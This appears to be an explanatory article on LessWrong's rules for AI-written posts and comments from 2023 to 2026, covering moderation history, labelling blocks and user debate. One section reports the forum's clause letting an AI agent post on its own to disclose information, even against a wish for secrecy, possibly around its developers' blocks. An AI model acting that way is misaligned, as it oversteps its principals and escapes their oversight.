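# LessWrong's policy on AI-written posts and comments

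## From informal moderation to the first written policy, 2023 to 2025

LessWrong is an internet forum about human reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009. A small team at the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure now runs the site, writes its software and moderates its discussions. Members publish essays, called posts, and comment on one another's. Since 2023 some of what they submit has come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as Claude or ChatGPT that generate text. The moderators dealt with such text case by case for two years, adopted a written policy in March 2025, and replaced most of that policy in March 2026 with a stricter rule on labelling.

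Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Users have karma too, and their votes count for more as it grows. A high score keeps a post in view and a low one pushes it out of sight, but only after a number of people have spent time reading it. A moderator therefore reads a new user's first submission before it appears, and can reject it. LessWrong calls members whose contributions go live without this check "approved users". A smaller number of people who have posted before still have to wait for review.

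### The influx of 2023

In early April 2023, about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023) announced stricter moderation. Many new people were joining, and they seemed to come to discuss AI, with no particular attachment to the forum's standards of argument. The team had seen this trend for a few years and thought it had become far more extreme in the last few months. Within a day or so, the team planned to start hiding new users' comments until a moderator approved them and to require a minimum karma, somewhere between 1 and 10, for voting.

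The announcement compared the forum to a university, which has room for undergraduates as well as professors but does not admit everyone who applies. In a follow-up comment, a moderator described a first post as something like an admissions essay, which should make its audience and main point clear in about three sentences. Posts about AI would face more scrutiny than others because there were so many of them. The moderator suggested that someone whose first attempt had fallen short spend about 16 hours on background reading and 4 hours thinking before trying again. These standards concerned the quality of newcomers' writing about AI, and the announcement did not mention AI-written text.

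Ruby, a member of the team, published a longer set of reflections on 20 April 2023, with a rough scale for the quality of submissions:

| Level | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|
| 7 | Work by the very top researchers |
| 6 | Work by aspiring researchers and the seriously engaged |
| 5 | Seems novel and interesting |
| 4 | Goes beyond beginners' questions |
| 3 | Does not seem badly wrong or confused |
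| 2 | Written well enough, or at least earnest |
| 1 | Written by a human |
| 0 | Spam |

Until then the moderators had approved anything at level 2 or above, often including posts they thought were poor, which they then voted down. Ruby now expected to require between level 2.5 and level 4, and a higher level if the number of newcomers kept rising. The scale places human authorship at the lowest level above spam. In April 2023 it was still natural to assume that a person had written anything better than spam.

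Ruby treated moderation as a sorting problem with two kinds of mistake, accepting a bad submission and rejecting a good one. At any given level of moderator skill, a stricter standard lets in fewer bad submissions but turns away more good ones. Which mistake matters more depends on volume. If a moderator wrongly accepts one bad submission in ten and five arrive each day, one gets through every other day, and readers can vote it down. If fifty arrive, five get through daily and start to fill the front page. It then becomes worth losing some good newcomers to keep bad submissions out. Ruby expected to make both kinds of mistake and proposed showing rejected submissions on a public page, usually with some indication of the reason, so that anyone could check the moderators' decisions.

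### AI text before there was a rule

Users had already started trying the new models on the forum. In March 2023 Chris Leong had GPT-4 write a critique of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds tend to converge on the same basic concepts. *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) includes a note in the model's voice that describes the post as an experiment and lists Leong's contributions. Leong contributed little, asking the model to merge two similar criticisms or separate them better, and to define one term. When John Wentworth, who had proposed the hypothesis, commented, Leong picked the points to answer and the paragraphs that seemed right, and GPT-4 combined them into a reply. Two years later, in the comments under LessWrong's first written policy, Leong wondered how a newer model would do and recalled that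 the post had received some upvotes, though a few votes on one post are weak evidence of what readers would accept.

Posts reporting a conversation with a chatbot were more common. A user objected to them in *LW is probably not the place for “I asked this LLM (x)…”* (2023), comparing them to accounts of dreams, which interest the dreamer much more than the listener, especially when the dreamer adds no commentary. The user would not have been surprised if the moderators eventually made a rule against them. A moderator who replied on 12 April 2023 was not confident about the right approach. The moderator found some of these posts interesting, such as one showing that GPT-4 could write a quine, a program that prints its own code, but thought they took so little effort to make that poor ones could easily pile up. For the time being, users could keep posting them, and the team would judge them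 like any other post. A newcomer's first post would have to be very good if it amounted to "I spoke to GPT-4".

The first proposal for a rule came from outside the team, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* (August 2024) by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and longtime contributor to the forum. The proposal would require people to improve any text that an AI has written or edited before posting it, unless they are posting it as a sample of AI writing. Someone who posts a model's answer as their own contribution should first check that its references exist and support its claims, and fix any errors. Someone who has a model edit their draft should check that each edit is an improvement, and then improve on it. Gwern did not want to ban AI as an aid to thinking and writing.

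Gwern argued that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it, because readers give their time in good faith, assuming the author tried to make the comment worth reading. By Gwern's reasoning, unedited model output fails this standard and gives readers nothing they couldn't get by pasting the same comment into a chatbot themselves. Gwern considered it spam and wanted it met with downvotes and bans.

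The moderators were already rejecting first posts that looked like raw LLM output, but they were less sure what to do about doubtful cases. One moderator described a small, regular stream of submissions from new users that were more likely than not written with AI help, and worried that it would be rude to tell the authors so if one accusation in three turned out to be false. The moderator once challenged an author, who explained that English was not their first language and that they had used a model to improve it. The moderator thought this was more reasonable than many uses.

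### The policy of March 2025

On 24 March 2025 LessWrong adopted its first written policy, because more and more posts and comments looked as if an LLM had written all or part of them. The approach was close to Gwern's. Authors could use AI as a writing or research assistant, but the moderators did not want unedited or lightly edited output. Authors had to add significant value beyond what the AI produced, bring the result up to a high standard, and vouch for everything in it.

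A "rough guideline" made these duties more concrete. Under it, authors should spend at least one minute on every 50 words, leave out any information they could not verify, had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant.

The time rule of one minute per 50 words works out to 30 minutes for a 1,500-word post. At 250 words a minute, reading such a post takes six minutes, so half an hour allows five readings, or two readings and 18 minutes of rewriting. That fits the stated purpose of giving authors enough time to read the text several times and edit it substantially. Most people need much longer to write 1,500 words of their own. The wording also let authors count time spent thinking about the subject or prompting the model, so they could meet the requirement while hardly editing the output.

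There were two exceptions for AI text that did not meet the standard. The first was for collapsible sections, parts of a post or comment that stay folded until the reader opens them. An author could put unedited AI text of any quality there, such as a transcript of a research conversation with a chatbot, as long as they labelled it and the rest made sense without it. The second was for AI text quoted as the object of discussion. The author had to mark it as a quotation and give some details of how it was produced, such as the model and the prompt. The quoted text had to be hard to replace with human-written text, and the author's own words around it had to say something substantial. A post on how a model answers moral questions could therefore quote the answers, but an AI-written paragraph on moral philosophy did not qualify just because it was in quotation marks.

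The policy also allowed AI agents, programs that can browse the site and submit content on their own, to act as co-authors if a person with an existing account was the main author, put in substantial thought and vouched for the result. An agent could post alone only if it had information that was not widely known and had a well-considered belief that publishing it would substantially raise the chance of a good future for humanity. This exception applied even if somebody wanted the information kept secret.

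The original text, preserved in an archived copy, did not distinguish between newcomers and regulars. LessWrong later added a note at the top that barred first-time writers from using any AI text and limited the rest of the guidance to established users.

### Why the policy failed

A year later the team admitted that the policy had not worked as written. According to LessWrong, the clause about style had turned the policy into a "de-facto ban" on LLM use, which the moderators enforced mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones.

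The last item in the rough guideline, style, overrode a policy that expressly allowed AI assistance, because it was the only condition a moderator could check by looking. Moderators could not tell from a finished post how many minutes its author had spent on it or which facts they had looked up. One moderator explained in the comments under LessWrong's policy that, with only a few minutes for each new user, it helped a great deal to be able to rely on cues of style. In the same discussion, a user who relied heavily on Claude asked for a ruling on two comments, one written with Claude's help that had 13 upvotes and one written without it that had one. A moderator thought the second comment was better, and that the first was probably fine on the other conditions but failed on style and might well have earned a warning.

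LessWrong similarly attributed the uneven treatment of new and established users to how the team had set up moderation. A moderator saw a new user's post before anyone else did, but an approved user's post went straight onto the site. A moderator might never come across it and recognise the style, or might do so only after readers had voted it to the top.

In September 2025, Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer by education, posted *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. The post discussed proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Hernandez argued that a ban on anything that could lead to human extinction cannot take effect until it is too late, and that lawmakers should instead ban measurable steps toward AGI, as nuclear treaties do with set quantities of plutonium. It became the second most upvoted post of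 its week.

Kave, a moderator, commented that much of Hernandez's text appeared to be verbatim LLM prose. Kave did not think it broke the letter of the policy, since Hernandez had clearly thought about the subject and had probably spent plenty of time per word. Kave's concern was with sentences that appealed to the author's professional experience. People who type out a strong claim themselves may notice that it goes further than they mean, but they are more likely to accept it as about right when a model has written it for them. Readers could not tell whether Hernandez had written these claims or accepted a model's wording.

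Hernandez replied that the ideas were her own, as was some of the phrasing Kave had picked out. An LLM had written the summary at the top. It had also trimmed and edited the rest, because a reader of an earlier post had told her to be less wordy. She thought it unfair to call this LLM writing and asked about the line between AI-written and AI-edited text, which the policy did not define. Other readers disagreed about the stylistic evidence. One had skimmed the post without noticing anything and said that lawyers can sound a lot like LLMs. Another listed the signs, including heavy use of bold type and needless asides in parentheses. A third routinely used most of those devices and saw nothing wrong with them.

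Kave then explained why a moderator had commented on a post that broke no rule. A post with so many votes sets a norm, Kave said, and an author whose work Kave had rejected would eventually point to it. Kave wanted to be able to answer that the post had been borderline and that a moderator had said so at the time. This reasoning shows the double standard, because it allows for a post to be rejected despite nearly as much editing as one that stayed up and had thousands of readers.

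Hernandez had asked about another post, which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had written with AI help. Kave had not liked the writing but had not noticed that an AI was involved, and took this as a sign that Shlegeris had kept enough control over the prose. Under this test, a post's acceptability depended partly on whether a moderator noticed the AI's involvement.

Kave also said that the team had written the policy largely for flagrant cases, such as users who posted nearly unedited ChatGPT output, and that moderators mostly decided case by case without appealing to written rules. If Kave rewrote the policy, it might require users to spend the minute per 50 words editing the output, and not count time spent thinking beforehand or guiding the model. Shlegeris's post would have broken that rule, and Kave was not sure it should. Hernandez favoured the change because a precise rule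 would at least make decisions look less subjective, and she decided to stop using LLMs to edit her posts. The time rule did not change until the team replaced it in March 2026.

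## What the current policy allows and what must be labelled

LessWrong lets authors publish text that an LLM wrote if they label it and keep it separate from their own. It announced this policy in March 2026, together with a new post editor that provides the required labels. The moderators now regulate text by where its wording came from instead of how many minutes the author spent on it.

### What counts as LLM output

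The policy's name for text that needs a label is "LLM output". The term covers:

- text that an LLM wrote by itself
- text that a person wrote and an LLM then edited substantially
- text that an LLM wrote and a person then edited

It leaves out:

- text that a person wrote and an LLM edited lightly
- text that a person wrote after using an LLM to find or develop the facts, arguments or examples in it
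- code

The announcement explains "substantially" only in a footnote, which says "We'll know it when we see it." The word applies only when a person wrote the first draft. If a model wrote it, the text needs a label however much a person edits it, so an author who rewrites nine out of ten sentences in a Claude draft must still label the result as LLM output. Under the 2025 policy, by contrast, authors made AI text acceptable by editing it heavily.

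Authors can do as much research with a model as they like without disclosing it, provided they write up the results themselves. If they "borrow language" from the model, the text no longer counts as human-written. One reader objected, caring much more about whether an LLM had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the words, and wanted authors to flag any AI-generated facts they had not checked. Another user replied that relying on bad AI information was ordinary bad research, much like searching Google carelessly.

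The exemption for code covers both code shown on the page and code that runs in a widget, a small interactive program inside a post.

### Content blocks

LLM output goes into an LLM content block. The author inserts the block from a menu in the editor and enters the model's name. The block shows that name at the top and a small mark at the end. Its text is in a sans-serif font, while the rest of the post is in a serif font.

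Authors can also put LLM output in a collapsible section. A section that contains only LLM output needs no content block. If it also contains human writing, the author has to put content blocks around the AI-written parts.

An AI agent can also add a block if the author shares the draft's editing link with it. According to LessWrong's instructions for agents, the block's header shows whatever model name the agent supplies, or "AI Agent" if it supplies none. To change the author's own text, an agent should by default make a suggestion that the author can accept or reject. A content block goes straight into the draft because it is already labelled. Under the same instructions, agents should also remind their users of the forum's policy on LLM writing.

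Under the policy's definitions, comments as well as posts can contain content blocks, but the sentence about automatic rejection refers specifically to posts. A moderator explained under LessWrong's 2025 policy that quick takes, the forum's short, informal posts, were held to a lower standard but still needed a human-written part that met it.

### Rulings on doubtful cases

Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator, distinguished light from heavy editing more usefully than the footnote does. An LLM edits lightly if it makes line edits and suggests changes to a fairly small number of individual sentences. It edits heavily if it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. The boundary lies somewhere between the two, so an author still can't be sure how to classify a text in which a model changed every third sentence.

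Users brought other cases to the comments under LessWrong's announcement, and moderators answered most of them:

| What the author does | Block needed? | Moderators' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dictates a draft and has a model tidy the transcript | No | Transcription is a different kind of use, if the editing after it is light |
| Asks a model for suggestions and types in the good ones | No | Not doing this for serious writing is arguably a mistake |
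| Moves a section because a model suggested it | No | Structural edits are fine |
| Has a model summarise a chat, then edits the summary heavily | Yes | The label can be "LLM+Human" |
| Uses a term or concept that came from a model | No | The clause on borrowed language is about whole phrases |
| Copies a heading or a whole phrase from a model | Yes | This counts as LLM content |
| Quotes a chatbot's answer, marked as a quotation | Probably | The rule was new, so the moderator did not enforce it |
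| Quotes another person's text that looks AI-written | Yes, or a collapsible section | The label can name the person and add "suspected LLM usage" |

The distinction between terms and phrases was a response to a user's complaint that the clause on borrowed language was unworkable. The user argued that anyone who regularly talks to LLMs will pick up words from them, and might have to avoid discussing a subject with a model in case it suggested the best term first. A moderator replied that the team had in mind things like the headings that ChatGPT and Claude often use, and encouraged people to talk to LLMs a lot while writing.

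In a harder example, another user had asked about using an LLM's words in a post. The LLM had described one of the user's experiences as a mental process "having reached equilibrium". Those words could count as either a term or a phrase, but using them is probably closer to what the policy permits, since the user planned to explain the idea without the model's help.

The advice was to put suspected AI text in a block or a collapsible section when quoting it, because the site's detector might otherwise reject the post of a person who was only quoting someone else.

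### Neel Nanda's objection

The longest exchange began with Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing and instructions to preserve his voice, and then edits the result. As he read the definitions, he would have had to label four of his popular posts as AI-written. All four had substantial LLM assistance, and his own editing ranged from light to heavy. He said he would have either broken such a rule or published on a personal blog. He preferred a tag for the whole post, with a scale for how much an LLM had contributed.

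The reply was that a scale would not serve the policy's purpose, because readers of a post marked as half AI-written cannot tell which statements come from the author's own mind. Nanda then suggested declaring that he stood by the piece as much as if he had written it all himself. One response was that people could not be trusted to make this judgement, especially the many new users who attach such declarations to poor AI text. A moderator said that this was nevertheless roughly the real standard for deciding what belongs in a block, but that people applied it surprisingly badly, including a number of users with high karma.

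The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, had similar problems with authors' own disclosures. Some people who had not used AI for writing added disclosures anyway, while some low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had edited the text substantially and endorsed it. In July 2026 the site stopped requiring disclosures and began labelling whole posts automatically with Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. The forum's experience supports the LessWrong moderators' doubts about self-assessment, but it also suggests that authors will misjudge what to put in LessWrong's content blocks.

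Authors like Nanda, who have used AI heavily but stand behind every statement, can ask LessWrong's moderators before publishing for permission to leave out the blocks. The moderator who proposed this admitted it would be a nuisance for the people involved, but did not know what else to do.

Nanda's four posts turned out to be fine. Habryka had not thought about transcription when considering the policy, and did not consider the posts slop (low-quality AI text). Another moderator said that the detector would not have flagged them and that they were acceptable if Nanda could answer for their claims.

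These answers were more lenient than the written rule. The definitions depend on how an author produced a text, but the moderators judged Nanda's posts largely by how they read, how the detector scored them and whether he would defend them. Raemon, another moderator, made an exception that isn't in the definitions, accepting processes like Nanda's even with "a lot of LLM editing", as long as they began and ended with a lot of human involvement, and particularly if nobody could tell the difference.

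Someone who knows only the definitions will therefore label text that the moderators would have accepted unlabelled. Nanda told the moderators that he had not understood their standard from the policy, and said they might reword it. He suggested "text written or dictated by a human", which a moderator thought reasonable. The definitions in LessWrong's announcement do not mention dictation.

### Is the policy a ban?

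The policy bans LLM output only when readers would take it for the author's own writing. An approved user can put an entire LLM-written post into a content block.

In April 2026, LessWrong automatically rejected an essay by James Miller, an economics professor at Smith College who has written on the site since its early days. Miller argued in the essay that AI would destroy most jobs, and he told readers that AI had helped write it. He had come to rely on AI for writing after a stroke two years earlier. A moderator told him that he could publish heavily AI-assisted work in a content block, under a title that indicated substantial co-authorship, and that the site does not check the text inside these blocks for AI writing.

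Miller said this was not easy for someone who isn't a programmer. He first inserted an empty block at the top and left the essay outside it. He then got the text into a block with ChatGPT's help, but the site treated the essay as already submitted. The moderator advised him to start a new post, because the site could not automatically re-evaluate one it had rejected.

When a user worried about making old drafts comply, a moderator replied that the new policy forbids very little that the old one allowed. That is a fair description of enforcement, since the 2025 clause on style had already ruled out most AI prose. The wording is stricter about AI drafts that an author has thoroughly reworked, which could once be presented as ordinary text and now must be labelled. It is looser about unedited AI text, which can now appear in full view. Previously, such text had to be collapsed unless it was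 itself the subject of discussion.

A label may still drive readers away. Nanda expected to read one as "high probability of slop", and another user already skipped most LLM sections. A third said content blocks would show which authors to ignore. One user advised Miller to describe exactly how he had worked with AI on his essay, because people would probably not read a piece simply marked as LLM-written.

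Blocks are also awkward for text that a person and an LLM wrote together. One user objected that good writing of this kind almost never divides into human parts and AI parts, and a moderator agreed that the feature did not match reality neatly. The team was considering ways to show more detail, such as the prompt and the amount of human editing, but every addition would make the system harder for authors and readers to understand.

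### Could readers see the blocks?

Claude wrote part of LessWrong's announcement, inside a content block that the announcement described as "visually distinct". Many readers did not find it distinct. Some thought the block ended after the first sentence or paragraph. One nearly posted a comment saying the announcement broke its own rule, then reread it and found the block. Another pointed out that the block was taller than a browser window, so a reader in the middle might see neither its beginning nor its end. Someone who followed the forum through a feed reader, which strips out the site's formatting, saw no sign of the block.

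Gwern had independently tried a similar contrast between fonts in late 2025 to mark editors' insertions on Gwern.net. Everyone who looked at it agreed that the difference was too small, and Gwern often missed it too. The site switched to a monospaced font, in which every character has the same width.

Habryka made the blocks unobtrusive on purpose. Habryka argued that readers did not need to be constantly aware of who had written what, as long as anyone curious could find out within about five seconds. A large, conspicuous box would discourage authors from labelling their AI text or from using AI at all, and Habryka wanted to avoid both. Raemon preferred something closer to a block quotation, so that people skimming would not mistake AI text for the main text.

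A moderator noted that people rarely comment to say a design works for them, so the problem may be smaller than the complaints suggest. But these readers missed the end of a block in a post introducing blocks, and someone who has never heard of blocks will probably do worse. Habryka expected people to learn the opening and closing marks eventually. Authors have less reason to avoid a subtle label, and a more visible one would not help readers if authors left it off.

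### New users

The rules for newcomers are stricter, and the two policy pages differ slightly on them. The March 2026 announcement kept the existing standard for new users and warned that a submission consisting largely of content blocks was "pretty unlikely" to win approval. The note on LessWrong's 2025 page, still there in August 2026, forbids first-time writers from including any AI text. Newcomers are safest leaving AI text out, because a first post with one labelled paragraph by Claude could pass under the announcement but would break the note's rule.

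Moderators had also refused to make exceptions under the 2025 policy for people who used AI because of a disability or because English was their second language. They argued that an author's reason for using AI does not improve the result, and that they had no time to check which reasons were genuine.

Approved users have more freedom, but LessWrong does not encourage them to fill posts with AI text. They can post it if they are confident people will want to read it, and they should pay attention to votes and comments. If too many such posts appear, the moderators will probably tell people to stop.

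### AI agents

The 2025 clause on AI agents remains in force. An agent needs a human co-author unless it is sharing little-known information that it believes would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

LessWrong says an AI is most likely to qualify for the exception if it is the only copy of itself, is at or beyond what most experts think AI can do, and is unknown to the public. That sounds like a secret system inside an AI company with something to disclose. One user suggested adding an email address for such agents, because their developers might block web pages that encourage whistleblowing. Agents that are unsure whether the exception applies should contact a moderator.

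An animal advocate welcomed the clause but objected that it covers only benefits to humanity, when an AI might have something important to report about the treatment of animals or of AIs themselves. The advocate compared the rule to a forum for adults where children could speak only if it helped the adults, so the children could not speak out against child abuse.

Another user thought the clause already covered these cases, because many people are distressed by animal suffering and a post that reduces it benefits them too. The same applies to people who care about AI welfare. The advocate replied that this makes the animals' interests depend on human sympathy. If everyone who cared about animals died, helping animals would no longer qualify, even though they would need help just as much.

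The other user doubted that anyone could safely drop the human point of view. Counting every organism equally might mean leaving an infection untreated, because the bacteria far outnumber the patient. The advocate answered that a human could have more than a million times the moral status of a bacterium. The two did not settle how to measure moral status or how much an AI would have, and the clause still refers only to humanity.

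Under the March 2026 rule, an agent's share of a co-authored post belongs in a content block, because whatever an agent writes is LLM output. An agent posting alone would presumably have to put its whole message in a content block. Otherwise, the detector might reject the disclosure that the exception is meant to allow.

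## Why the moderators restrict AI text and what users object

LessWrong's moderators restrict unlabelled AI text mainly because they think it misleads readers about what an author believes. They also think most of it is poor, and worry that large amounts of fluent prose will make careful work harder to find. Users have disputed each of these reasons, and some think the rule does the most harm to people who follow it honestly.

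### The testimony argument

The March 2026 policy took its central idea from an essay on the forum, TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). Testimony here means a statement that a person makes from their own beliefs and can answer questions about. The argument has four steps:

1. When people read someone's words, they care about the thinking behind them, perhaps more than about the words themselves.
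2. As of 2025, an LLM's text has no such thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore cannot do the job that human text does in communication.
4. People should therefore not share it as if someone had written it, and readers should not read it that way.

TsviBT argues that what a reader does after reading a text depends on how it was produced. This is a reply to the obvious objection that two identical texts have the same effect on a reader, however they were written. Someone who reads a surprising claim wants to ask what it is based on and how sure the author is. Readers also learn over time whom to trust on which subjects, and this is harder when an author disowns a false claim because a chatbot wrote it.

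In the essay's example of hearsay, David thinks a group should shut Alice out because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one witness. Nobody can trace a claim in LLM text back to its source this way, because the model restates what many unnamed people have written.

Commenters mostly objected to step 2. One wrote that anyone who talks to these models can see thoughts behind the words. Another described GPT-5 working through a science problem, writing code and correcting itself. TsviBT granted that models may have the mental states needed for grammar or recalling facts, but thought they lacked the deeper ones that produce new concepts.

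The policy avoids this dispute by dropping step 2. According to LessWrong, it is enough that someone other than the named author produced the words. Plagiarism misinforms readers about what the author believes, in addition to stealing credit, which is the usual objection to it. A reader may ask why the author is so confident of some claim, and the author may reread the sentence and find that they aren't. This could happen just as easily if a friend had written it. A commenter on the essay made the same point about human ghostwriters, who were never a problem on this scale because they cost so much more than a chatbot.

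One user worried about the word "testimony", since a model asked to recite its own instructions seems to give a kind of testimony. The reply under LessWrong's announcement was that the policy takes no position on whether a model can give testimony, and holds only that AI text is not the testimony of the person who publishes it.

This weaker argument also answers most of one user's complaint about "biochauvinism", which asked whether LessWrong would ban insights from extraterrestrials because they had different brains. By the policy's reasoning, an extraterrestrial's essay would mislead readers only if it were posted under someone else's name. The complaint is stronger against the separate rule on AI agents, which nearly always requires a human main author. Another user wanted models to have their own accounts, gain and lose karma, and say whether they endorsed text written with their help,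 an arrangement that would at least give readers someone to hold responsible.

Raemon, the moderator who wanted more visible content blocks, worried less about false "I" statements than about authors breaking an implied promise that every statement is interesting and adds something to a wider conversation, whether or not it is the author's opinion. An author could believe every sentence in ten AI-written paragraphs and still break this promise by never asking which of them were worth reading. Unlike the policy's argument, this one would be much weaker if models wrote better paragraphs, and Raemon expected to reconsider when their writing improved.

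None of these versions applies equally to all writing. A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeating a simple arithmetic rule takes every positive whole number to 1. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. The number would be just as valuable if an LLM had found it, because readers could check it, but the accounts would be worthless if an LLM had made them up. Most posts on the forum fall between the two, with arguments readers can assess and experiences they have to take on trust.

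### Do people mean what they write themselves?

One user said readers should be able to trust that an author won't reread a post and find it wasn't what they meant. Another replied that purely human writing fails this test too. The answer under LessWrong's announcement was that it does, but that the problem is much worse with LLM writing.

A user who wrote a long essay against the March 2026 policy argued that people make careless mistakes and choose poor wording, and that readers have always sorted this out in the comments. The user wanted to see a significant example of an LLM changing an author's meaning. Seth Herd, who debated the essay with the user, thought people often make claims they don't really endorse, but much less often than LLMs do by default.

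Neither of them had figures. Still, readers can learn to discount what a person says if that person habitually overstates things, whereas they learn nothing about any of a hundred authors when a model overstates things for all of them.

### The NATO thread and the question of endorsement

The harder question is whether authors can make a model's words their own by checking and endorsing them. It came up in November 2025, four months before the current policy, under Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's post *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping* (2025), which argued that Western armies had far too few drones and had not adapted their tactics. Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong administrator, found the post useful but asked Gietelink Oldenziel to put text this close to LLM output in a collapsible section in future. He also said the moderators would have rejected the post if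 it had come from a new user.

Gietelink Oldenziel answered that the facts and structure came from a handwritten draft, based on several years of following the subject as an amateur. The author had used the model only to make the prose flow, which took a long time to do by hand. Removing every trace of AI style would use up the time saved. The guideline at the time required 20 minutes' work for a post of this length, about 1,000 words, and the author had spent at least three hours.

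Habryka replied that wording carries information, often more than the listed facts do. A model that turns notes into prose has to choose qualifiers and logical connections, and those choices add claims. Given the notes "drones cheap" and "tanks vulnerable", for example, it might write that cheap drones have made tanks obsolete. Neither the causal claim nor the degree of certainty was in the notes. Habryka wanted statements of confidence to come from the author, because readers can't tell a model's guess from something the author meant.

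The discussion of the post's subject gives this some support. A commenter who had worked at the Pentagon agreed that drones were important, but denied that NATO was "dangerously unaware" of them or that the American Abrams tank was "dangerously outdated". These disputes are about degree, where it matters most whether the author chose the words. The post also says that Russia and Ukraine make 3 to 5 million drones a year, and that Ukraine makes about 4,000 a day of one common type, which is roughly 1.5 million a year. The figures may count different things, but the post does not explain how they fit together, a slip that people writing without AI also make.

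However, Gietelink Oldenziel stayed to answer questions and offered more sources when a reader wanted them. Readers could therefore do much of what, according to the testimony argument, AI text prevents them from doing.

Another user said the post was indistinguishable from unedited ChatGPT output and voted it down. The post's author asked why anyone would walk when they could bike. The user responded with what looks like a chatbot's list of objections, including that posting AI text is like sending a delivery robot to a meetup to talk for you. The joke supports both sides, since the list is a reasonable summary of the case against AI text and readers could judge it without knowing who believed it.

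Habryka accepted that AI text could reflect an author's confidence if the author had really succeeded in making it sound like them and stood behind it as they would their own words. TsviBT also accepted that the objection weakens as the author changes more of the text, or if the author was ready to correct any of a hundred points and found them all correct.

But TsviBT doubts that authors have much reason to use AI text even then. In TsviBT's view, authors shouldn't post surprising claims they haven't investigated, and if they have investigated them, they could write something more interesting themselves. If the text contains nothing surprising, it is hard to see why anyone should post it. This argument doesn't address people who know their subject but write badly or slowly, which is the problem Gietelink Oldenziel described.

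The remaining disagreement is about whether people check AI text as well as they think. One user dictated posts, had Claude tidy the transcripts, and reported that Claude had not added or left out any points. The user later reread the results, found them "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by hand, but mostly blamed the lack of detail in their own dictation.

Readers can also be wrong about what a model wrote. A commenter on TsviBT's essay worried that a model might have supplied two personal statements in Buck Shlegeris's AI-assisted post. Shlegeris then published his original draft, which contained both statements word for word.

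If endorsement is what matters, the policy's focus on wording leaves a gap. Under the March 2026 definitions, an author can publish claims they don't understand without a label, as long as they put them in their own words. A user commenting on LessWrong's announcement suggested asking whether an author can defend each claim without using an LLM. Their example was a post on solar storms, researched with AI help, that LessWrong had selected for promotion. Another user said that an expert had found its plasma physics mostly wrong. The person who had defended its selection then tentatively conceded that it contained more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought the main thesis was fine and the complaints about AI research were misplaced.

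### Quality and attention

The moderators' second reason is that AI submissions have been worse on average, and someone has to read them to find the good ones. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, a moderator said that checking whether such a post was reasonable often took too much effort. When unsure, the moderators sometimes let a post through and relied on automatic limits on how often its author could post. Those limits would not stop a large influx of AI text.

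The same moderator guessed that AI writing would have to match at least the top half of LessWrong users, and perhaps the top quarter, before it did more good than harm. The moderator thought a site full of merely acceptable text would leave readers unsure what was accurate and whether anybody believed it.

In November 2025 Habryka judged that AI was not yet better than the median LessWrong commenter at the forum's kind of writing. Around March 2026 a moderator urged a critic to look through the public list of rejected posts and say whether allowing such text without a label would improve the site. AI has improved a great deal since then, and by the autumn of 2026 it was solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The average AI-written submission may still not be good, because the people submitting them may give the model very little to work with.

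The moderators' experience is also a skewed sample. They see every bad first post, while a skilled author's AI-assisted work can pass without anyone noticing. One user said they had nearly always found great value in posts by Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who writes with models, even though some sentences sounded like AI. Another argued in 2025 that a long conversation with a critical model could reduce the number of bad posts. This user had asked a model how an alignment researcher would respond to a draft, which was now much better and still unpublished. The current policy allows this kind of help.

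Critics would rely on readers' votes to filter AI text. One, in an essay against the policy, saw no reason why readers could not vote down low-effort AI posts. Gietelink Oldenziel took the lively discussion under the NATO post as a sign that only a loud minority minded the style. Habryka thought that if the platform accepted unmarked AI text, it would collapse fairly quickly or have to drastically change how it handles votes and attention.

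As a check on AI text, voting can't save the time readers spend before they vote, and readers may vote on a quick impression. Raemon had seen posts that were clearly AI slop reach about 20 karma. Raemon also described a user who presented an AI-written comment as a decent example but agreed, after some pushback, that it meant less than it seemed to. A defender of voting could answer that people upvote shallow human posts too, so AI mainly makes an old problem larger.

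Better models would weaken this argument about quality, but they would not affect the policy's version of the testimony argument, because even a brilliant essay can misreport the beliefs of the person whose name is on it.

### Fluent prose as a signal

Readers who don't have time to read every post use good writing as a rough sign of good thinking. Herd argued that this stops working if AI makes everyone an excellent writer without improving their ideas. A user commenting on LessWrong's announcement called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", meaning evidence that the author has put in effort, and thought AI greatly reduced the effort required.

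Herd said that making things sound better does not usually win votes on LessWrong, but also that readers find good ideas by noticing good writing. The essay points out a tension between these claims. Herd saw no contradiction, because the forum restricts writing to people and so things that sound better there usually are better.

This argument becomes stronger as AI prose improves, until the ideas improve as well. Herd admitted that it has a drawback, because good thinkers who write badly already lose out. AI could help them, but readers would then have trouble telling them from everyone else.

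The critic found this more convincing than the other reasons for the policy, and proposed measuring effort directly. LessWrong could record how long an author spent on a draft and how many edits they made, then promote the posts that took the most work. Herd liked the idea but thought it would need some tricky algorithms, and that the moderators' rule was much easier to implement. LessWrong's editor now also lets AI agents work on drafts, which would make effort harder to measure. An agent could make hundreds of small edits over several hours, and LessWrong would have to separate the agent's work from the author's.

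The critic also suggested an optional category of AI-free posts, so that readers who dislike AI writing could filter for them and everyone else could carry on as before. But someone would still have to decide which posts qualified, using authors' own reports or a detector. Readers who did not know about the filter would still mistake AI text for the author's own writing.

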